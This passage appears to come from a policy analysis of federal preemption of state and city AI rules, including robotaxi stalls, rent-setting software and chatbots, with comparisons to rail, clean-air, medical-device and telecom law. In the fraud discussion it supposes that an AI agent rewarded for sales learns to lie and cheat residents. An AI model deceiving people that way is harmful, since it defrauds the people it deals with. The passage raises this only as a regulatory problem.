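The bill's wording is weakest on incident reporting. Elsewhere the bill usually refers to a "frontier model", a defined term for the most powerful systems, but the reporting area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". A robotaxi's driving software is an AI model, and blocking a fire engine is arguably a safety incident, so Waymo could claim that a state may not require it to report one. The state would answer that the heading refers to "frontier AI", that the listed examples include stolen models and catastrophic harm, and that the sponsors had other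 laws in mind. The state should win, but the simplest remedy would be to add the word "frontier".

This would matter more if the SELF DRIVE Act also passed, because a broad reading of section 9 would stop states from requiring reports of stalls, which the other bill would still allow.

The fourth savings clause may also leave out cities. It protects rules on purchases by "State governments", while the rest of the section mentions political subdivisions separately. A judge might infer from this that Congress meant only the states, although the Supreme Court has read "State" to include cities in other statutes. A city that wanted its AI suppliers to pass a safety audit might then have to show that it was acting as an ordinary customer.

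The bill would also leave gaps in the area it regulates. A developer whose model fell below the 10^26 threshold would owe no federal duties, but section 9 would still stop states from making it disclose catastrophic risks. Large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, while section 9 would take effect without delay. Some supporters quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

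### The floors of 19 November

On 19 November, Trahan released a new outline that changes section 9 to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws more protective than the federal act would stand, and the federal rules would prevail where a state's law was weaker. The full text was not yet public at the end of November.

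On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports from the most advanced developers, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

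Reporting deadlines show what the change would mean. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. A 15-day federal ceiling would have relaxed the rule in New York and Illinois. A 15-day floor would leave both states' rules unchanged and bind developers in states that have none. Deadlines are easy to compare, but when each of two laws is stricter on a different point, someone would have to decide which is more protective.

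### Four local harms

The table applies the three texts to rules a state or city might adopt about four harms. It leaves out other federal laws, such as the Vehicle Safety Act, and limits that a state puts on its own cities.

| Harm | Possible state or city rule | 2025 moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled robotaxi | Driverless cars must clear the lane within 10 minutes | Probably barred | Survives | Survives |
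| Stalled robotaxi | The company must report every blocked fire engine | Probably barred | Survives | Probably survives |
| Stalled robotaxi | The company must test new software around fire engines before release | Probably barred | Probably barred | Survives |
| Rent-setting agent | Landlords may not use a program that draws on rivals' private data | Probably barred | Survives | Survives |
| Rent-setting agent | Nobody may train a rent-setting model on such data | Barred | Barred | Survives |
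| Chatbot that harms a teenager | The operator must show a crisis line | Barred | Survives | Survives |
| Chatbot that harms a teenager | The developer must train the model not to advise self-harm | Barred | Barred | Survives |
| Agent that defrauds residents | Nobody may deceive a consumer | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Agent that defrauds residents | The developer must test agents for fraud before release | Barred | Barred | Survives, unless it concerns catastrophic risk |

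The executive order and the FTC's draft statement would not change any of these entries without a court ruling. As their sponsors describe them, the November bills that set floors would leave all nine rules in place.

The Justice Department's settlement limits the private data on which RealPage may train its models, but the June draft would have barred states from imposing the same limit on every company. States could still have stopped landlords from using RealPage's program, as most of the local bans do. Berkeley's original ban on selling the program would have been harder to classify. The draft preserved rules on distributing and offering AI products, but RealPage could have compared the ban to California's ban on selling meat.

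Either Obernolte and Trahan bill would still let a family sue if a chatbot harmed their child. The June draft expressly kept remedies under state common law. The FRONTIER Act does not, but its protection for generally applicable requirements should cover an ordinary injury claim. The wording matters because, in *Durnell*, a federal ban on state "requirements" blocked a lawsuit. The clause on minors would also let states require changes to the model itself, because it lacks the condition attached to the clause on deployers.

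The federal duties would not cover most local harms, including most fraud. The FRONTIER Act counts theft by an AI agent as catastrophic only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. If an agent telephoned 400 people in one city and cheated each of them out of $5,000, the total would be $2 million, or 0.2 percent of the threshold. The June draft would have added penalties for people who commit fraud using AI. Those penalties would have done little if a company rewarded its agent for sales and the agent learned to lie, without the company ever intending fraud. State consumer protection law, which every proposal would leave in place, would have to deal with that case.

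None of the texts would give a city any power that its state has withheld, so Austin still could not set the 10-minute deadline. Even if some of the Texas AI act's prohibitions were preempted, its ban on local AI rules could remain in force because that ban does not regulate development. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general receive companies' reports and sue over violations, but gives city attorneys no similar role.

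### The case for each design

The sponsors of the July bill argued for one clear national standard in place of differing state ones. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) stresses that the duties would fall on the largest developers, not on start-ups. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, argues more broadly for a single rulebook. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a wide-ranging AI bill, citing the risk of fragmentation, but he signed it.

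Bullock offers a better argument for federal rules, which is that states lack the capacity to oversee AI companies. Illinois requires outside audits, but its regulators have no explicit power to write detailed standards for them. The companies would choose and pay their auditors, who would compete by being lenient. California's law requires developers to publish safety plans, and Bullock thinks xAI complied with a cursory one. He believes the Commerce Department could write and enforce better standards than any state agency.

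Like Esty's argument about expertise, this supports federal rules but not a ceiling. Bullock himself thought the June draft would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so broad preemption could lock in the rules of 2026 while the technology changed. He would accept preemption limited to the subjects the federal rules cover. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* called the draft "a disastrous proposal" that would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass protections. On the right, Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

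The case for uniform rules is strongest for training, because building a separate model for each state would be expensive. The June draft therefore chose the right kind of rule to centralise, but it offered no federal replacement for most of the state rules it would have barred. A ceiling on state training rules would be easier to defend if it began when a federal standard on the same subject took effect.

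The FRONTIER Act's ceiling instead covers reports and audits, where uniformity is less necessary because one set of tests can serve several states. A catastrophe could also harm people far beyond the state whose lax rules allowed it, which is a reason for a floor under Glicksman and Levy's reasoning. The companies' best reply is that several states' auditors could demand access to the same secret material, which would cost money and increase the risk of theft. Congress could address this by requiring states to accept a federally licensed audit while still letting them ask for faster or fuller reports.

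For city streets, the definitions matter more than the choice between the July ceiling and the November floor. Both would leave nearly every rule in the table in place, while the June draft would have barred four of the nine.

### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Unless it passes before January, it will lapse with the self-driving and privacy bills, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. CCIA and its allies will then face a Democratic House majority less likely to accept a broad ceiling, and one of the July bill's two lead sponsors now prefers a floor. A floor would give up much of the uniformity Obernolte wanted, so his support for the new version may be hard to keep.

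A House majority can block a ceiling, but enacting a floor also requires Senate passage and either the president's signature or a veto override. The administration has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws. If Congress passes nothing, states will keep their present powers, and the Justice Department's task force can keep challenging their laws in court.

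## What designs lie between a floor and a ceiling?

Congress can also set one national rule and let states or cities depart from it under certain conditions. It has done this for trains, car exhaust, medical devices and cell towers. Rail law is the closest comparison with robotaxis, because cities have spent decades fighting railroads over speed and blocked streets.

### An exception for local hazards

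Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, rail safety rules must be nationally uniform "to the extent practicable". Once a federal rule covers a subject, the U.S. Code allows a stricter state rule only if that rule is necessary to eliminate or reduce an "essentially local safety or security hazard", is not incompatible with federal law, and does not unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

Courts have read "essentially local" narrowly. In July 1991 a train derailed at the Cantara Loop, a bend near Dunsmuir in northern California, and spilled a chemical that killed fish and plants along 40 miles of the Sacramento River. California's utilities commission later ordered railroads to keep the track around the loop stronger than federal rules required. The loop is on a steep slope and is the sharpest bend on any main line in the state. A trial judge thought this combination distinctive enough,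 but the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Union Pacific Railroad Company v. California Public Utilities Commission* (2003). It accepted that a hazard need not be unique, but held that national standards must be unable to deal with it adequately. Steep curves are common on mountain railways, and more than 10,000 miles of North American track run beside water.

Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the federal standard works. The court reasoned that if federal track rules were too weak for the Cantara Loop, they would be too weak for similar curves elsewhere, and the federal government could strengthen them. California had to wait for stronger federal rules, although one disaster had already damaged the river.

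A local rule can fail the test even when the hazard exists in only one place. In February 2005 the District of Columbia's council banned shipments of explosives, poisonous gases and similar cargo within 2.2 miles of the U.S. Capitol, to prevent a terrorist attack on them. The railroad company CSX sued and won an order blocking the ban within three months. In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Williams* (2005), the D.C. Circuit thought the ban probably failed all three conditions. The judges regarded the safety of the Capitol as a national concern. A federal rule also let each railroad write a security plan to suit its own operations, and the ban took away part of that choice. The judges thought the burden on commerce would be heavy if other places copied the District, and California's senate was already considering a similar ban for every city of more than 50,000 people. They added that rerouting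 the trains would move some of the risk to other towns, which is the kind of spillover that Glicksman and Levy accept as a reason for a ceiling.

The exception did work in Shakopee, Minnesota, where a main line runs down the middle of a downtown street with traffic on both sides. One mile of the line has ten level crossings, where six accidents had happened in five years. The railroad had long chosen to run trains through downtown at 10 mph, but Union Pacific upgraded the track and planned to run them at 30 mph. The city petitioned the state's transport commissioner, who held a hearing and set a 10 mph limit until the company and the city improved the crossings.

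The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the city's train speed limit in *In Re the Speed Limit for the Union Pacific Railroad* (2000). The judges read "necessary" as reasonably necessary, so the city did not have to try every other remedy first. The limit delayed Union Pacific's trains by 11 to 13 minutes, and the company warned of the cumulative delay if many towns set similar limits. The court replied that applying that argument strictly to every local hazard would deprive the exception of its force, though the same argument later helped CSX in Washington.

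Minnesota was less successful with a law that capped trains at 30 mph through the town of Orr. Courthouse News reported that about 16 trains a day used substandard track and crossings there, some of them carrying hazardous material. In *Duluth, Winnipeg, and Pacific Railway Company v. City of Orr* (2008), the Eighth Circuit held that the cap was not needed to address an essentially local hazard. The outcomes probably differed because poor track is a common danger, while few towns have a railway running down a shopping street.

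### Cities and blocked crossings

The rail exception applies to a "State". Plymouth, Michigan, regularly fined CSX for blocking streets for more than five minutes, relying on its power under the state constitution to control its streets. The Sixth Circuit's *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. City of Plymouth, Michigan* (1996) held that a city could not use the exception, even with power delegated by its state. The U.S. Supreme Court has since read "State" in the trucking law to include cities, so another court might now decide differently. Shakopee avoided the problem by asking the state to make the rule.

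The rail case closest to San Francisco's blocked fire engines comes from Weyauwega, Wisconsin. Stopped trains there forced police cars, fire engines and ambulances to take long detours, so the city banned trains from standing on a crossing for more than 10 minutes and issued citations worth more than $25,000. In 2018 a state appeals court ruled that federal law preempted the ordinance (Potter, 2018, *City Railroad Ordinance Preempted by Federal Law*). The judges held that slower emergency response was a widespread problem that national standards could address. No national standard limited how long a train could block a crossing, so the result for Weyauwega was close to preemption without a standard.

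Limits on blocked crossings have also been preempted under two different federal statutes. Plymouth's ordinance lost partly because the company could comply only by running shorter or faster trains, which would affect the accident rate. That made the ordinance a railroad safety rule, and the city could not use the exception for such rules. Ohio's limit failed for nearly the opposite reason. An opinion that CSX (2022) reprinted in a filing with the U.S. Supreme Court described delayed ambulances and fire engines as "uniquely different local safety problems" but reasoned that they did not concern the safe operation of trains. The rail safety exception therefore did not apply, and another federal law on rail transport preempted the limit.

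### The exception applied to school buses

Suppose Congress adopts a national standard for automated driving and includes the rail exception. Austin then bars robotaxis from its streets during the hours when school buses run, hours when its school district asked Waymo to stop operating in 2025. Austin's rule would probably fail because the hazard is not specific to Austin. Children board buses in every town, Waymo's cars passed buses in Atlanta too, and one cause was software shared by the whole fleet. A national standard could address the hazard, and under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Austin's rule would fail even though the standard had not addressed it.

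Waymo would also have a good argument that the rule was incompatible with federal law. The SELF DRIVE Act would let each company write its own safety case, much as the federal rail rule let CSX write its own security plan. A court could hold that a local ban took away a choice Congress had given the company.

Austin would do better with a rule for one street, where buses stop just beyond a blind bend and cars have already passed them. Such a combination would resemble Shakopee's. Texas law now bars Austin from making that rule, so the state would have to make it or let the city do so.

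The courts' caution makes more sense for trains than for robotaxis. A train cannot leave its track, so a speed limit or a ban in one town affects the whole line and may send dangerous cargo through other towns. A robotaxi can usually drive around a closed area. For robotaxis, Congress could instead allow local rules that a company can obey without changing its vehicles or its service elsewhere. It could also limit how much of a city, and how many hours of the day, these rules may cover, so that a council could not close the whole city one street at a time.

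### California's waiver

The Clean Air Act forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars, but allows a waiver for any state that had such standards before 30 March 1966, which only California did. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in judging its standards at least as protective as the federal ones "in the aggregate", that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they are inconsistent with the act's own requirements for vehicle standards, such as giving manufacturers enough time. Other states may copy California's standards but may not write different ones, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards.

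Unlike the rail exception, this design doesn't require California to show that its air pollution is different in kind from pollution elsewhere, and it requires the EPA to justify a refusal. The design served California well for decades, but it did not protect the state from changes of government. The EPA withdrew part of a waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022.

In 2025 Congress bypassed the EPA and cancelled three waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house strike down recent agency rules. One of the waivers covered California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that a waiver was not a rule under the act. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June, and California and ten other states sued the same day. The act also forbids an agency to reissue a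 cancelled rule in substantially the same form without new legislation, so a later administration might not be able to restore the waivers on its own.

A similar waiver for robotaxis could go to the state with the longest experience with them, which would again be California. Other states could then choose between its rules and the federal ones. This would limit the patchwork of state rules, but Austin would have no say unless Texas adopted California's rules.

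### Waivers on request

Some federal laws let cities ask for an exception directly. Federal law bars state and local medical device requirements that differ from the federal ones, but a state or city may ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to exempt a rule. The agency may agree if the rule is stricter than the federal requirement, or if "compelling local conditions" require it and obeying it would not break federal law. In 1980 the FDA ruled on a batch of state laws about hearing aid sales and exempted only some of them.

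The law on transporting hazardous materials works similarly. According to *Preemption of State & Local Laws*, from the U.S. Department of Transportation, a state, city or tribe must first acknowledge that federal law preempts its rule. The department may then let the rule stand if it gives the public "at least as much protection" as federal law and does not unreasonably burden commerce. The department also decides whether federal law preempts a rule, as it did for Houston's fire code in PHMSA's *Houston, TX Requirements on Storage of Hazardous Materials During Transportation* (2006).

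Both waivers are at the agency's discretion, and the agency may be reluctant to admit that a local rule improves on its own. Small cities may not have the staff to prepare an application. Delay could be a bigger problem for fast-changing software. A waiver request might wait for months, as Austin's evidence about Waymo's school bus recall did. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a local rule take effect if the agency does not answer within, say, 60 days.

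### Old laws, expiry dates and shared enforcement

A grandfather clause exempts existing laws from preemption. When Congress added ceilings to the credit reporting act in 1996, it preserved particular provisions in California, Massachusetts and Vermont. Vermont's provision covered the exchange of information between affiliated companies, a subject on which California's later rule failed. A grandfather clause makes a bill easier to pass, because states that acted early lose little. But it protects the places that legislated first, which may not be where the harm is greatest. A city that gets its first robotaxis in 2029 would have no earlier ordinance to preserve.

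A sunset makes the preemption expire on a set date. The June 2026 AI draft had a three-year limit, but Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still called the preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The history of the credit reporting ceilings gives his doubts some support, since Congress made them permanent just before they were due to expire. A sunset also leaves Congress with little evidence when it decides whether to renew the ban, because no state will have been able to test the rules that the ban blocked.

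Another design keeps one national standard but lets others besides the federal government enforce it. The children's online privacy act already allows state attorneys general to sue. The June draft would have done the same for AI, and would have let them receive companies' confidential audit and safety information. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described this as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". Attorneys general can only enforce duties the standard contains, though, so they cannot help a fire chief with blocked streets if the standard doesn't cover them.

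Congress gave injured people a similar role in rail law in 2007. They can sue a railroad under state law for breaking a federal standard or a plan the railroad itself wrote under federal rules. This approach would suit robotaxis well. If a company promised in its safety case that its cars would stop for school buses, an injured child could sue it for breaking that promise, and the jury would not have to create a standard.

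### Data, answers and streets

A federal law could leave cities little power to regulate but require companies to give them data that San Francisco and Austin could not demand. Los Angeles has already required rental scooter companies to send it their scooters' locations. A rider sued over the loss of privacy, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022. The rider's worry was reasonable, because trip records can show where a person lives or worships. A list of vehicle stalls with their times, places and causes would give a city most of what it needs without identifying passengers.

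Companies could also be required to answer local complaints. A 2008 federal law requires railroads to run a telephone line for reports of broken signals and vehicles stuck on the track. California's two-minute rule for robotaxis at emergency scenes is stronger, since it requires a company to move its cars. A duty only to reply would have done little for Austin's school district, because Waymo replied and refused the district's request. Companies should at least have to explain, by a deadline, what they will change or why they won't, and send a copy to a regulator that can restrict their permits.

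Cities could also keep control over the time, place and manner of an activity while a higher government regulates the technology. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 does something like this for mobile phone masts. It preserves local zoning, but a city may not ban wireless service, unreasonably favour one company over another, or refuse a mast because of the effects of radio emissions that meet federal limits. The city must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons supported by evidence, and the company can challenge a refusal in court. Roswell, Georgia, published its detailed reasons for rejecting a T-Mobile mast 26 days after telling the company of the decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this was too late.

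A robotaxi version of the telecommunications law could let a city choose pick-up points, close certain streets at certain hours and set a deadline for removing stalled cars, but not ban the service or judge the software. Cities know about the matters they would control. But copying the law too closely would be a mistake, because it rules out the main safety objection that residents raise against masts. A council would need to be able to cite blocked fire engines as a reason for closing a street. Small towns might also struggle to produce written evidence on time.

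### Who decides which rule is more protective?

All these designs avoid some of the difficulty of a plain floor. Trahan's November outline, for example, would spare "more protective" state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast noted that it was unclear who would decide which laws qualified.

Suppose a federal floor requires companies to clear stalled cars within 30 minutes and to report every stall longer than 5 minutes. A city requires them to clear the cars within 10 minutes but to report only stalls longer than 20 minutes. The city's rule is stricter about clearing and looser about reporting, so how much of it the floor preempts depends on how the law compares the two rules.

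| Method of comparison | Time to clear the car | Stalls the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Each duty separately | 10 minutes | Over 5 minutes |
| Whole rules, if the city's is more protective | 10 minutes | Over 20 minutes |
| Whole rules, if the federal one is more protective | 30 minutes | Over 5 minutes |

Comparing each duty separately, as the health privacy rule broadly does, is easier for a judge and keeps every federal protection, but it produces a combination of duties that neither government chose. In 1977 Congress changed the Clean Air Act so that California's standards had to be as protective as the federal ones as a whole rather than one by one. This let the state accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide in exchange for a tighter one on nitrogen oxides, which mattered more for its smog.

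Sometimes separate comparison is impossible. Suppose a federal standard forbids driverless cars to enter bike lanes, while a city orders them to pull into one when a fire engine approaches. Over a year, the city's rule prevents 30 fire engine delays but puts a car in a cyclist's way 12 times. The city's rule is more protective only if one encounter with a cyclist does less harm than two and a half fire engine delays. The word "protective" doesn't settle which is worse, so somebody has to decide.

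Courts are independent but poorly equipped for this role. The D.C. Circuit refused to judge whether the federal rail security rule was adequate and left that to the agencies. Courts can be slow. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the Cantara Loop more than five years after the railroads sued. Judges can also disagree, as they did over whether to count the effect of other towns copying a rule.

A federal agency has more technical staff, but it would be judging a rule that competes with its own, and its decision might change after an election. The Minnesota court preferred a neutral state agency, which had heard from both the railroad and Shakopee. Relying on a state agency is attractive if the state has a capable regulator, but less so in a state like Texas that opposes local rules.

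Private suits can bring forward cases that officials ignore. But juries usually consider a rule only after someone is injured, and two juries may disagree about the same rule, so companies would have little guidance in advance. Suits work better for enforcing a duty that someone else has already defined, as in the 2007 rail amendment.

Buzbee proposed that, in climate law, a committee of senior federal officials and state representatives should judge claims that overlapping laws conflict too severely. The committee would take evidence before anyone could go to court, which would stop companies from winning on hypothetical conflicts. This process might suit a dispute between California and the federal government, but it would be cumbersome for one about a single bus stop.

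The Clean Air Act's division of authority seems better for local rules. The government that wants the rule judges whether it is more protective, and the agency can reject that judgement only if it is arbitrary. For a street rule, a council could publish its reasons and evidence, and the rule would take effect unless the company showed a regulator that the rule made people less safe overall. Some bad rules would last a few months, but closing three streets by mistake does limited damage. A local rule that required a company to change its software could do much more damage, so it should take effect only after the regulator approves it.
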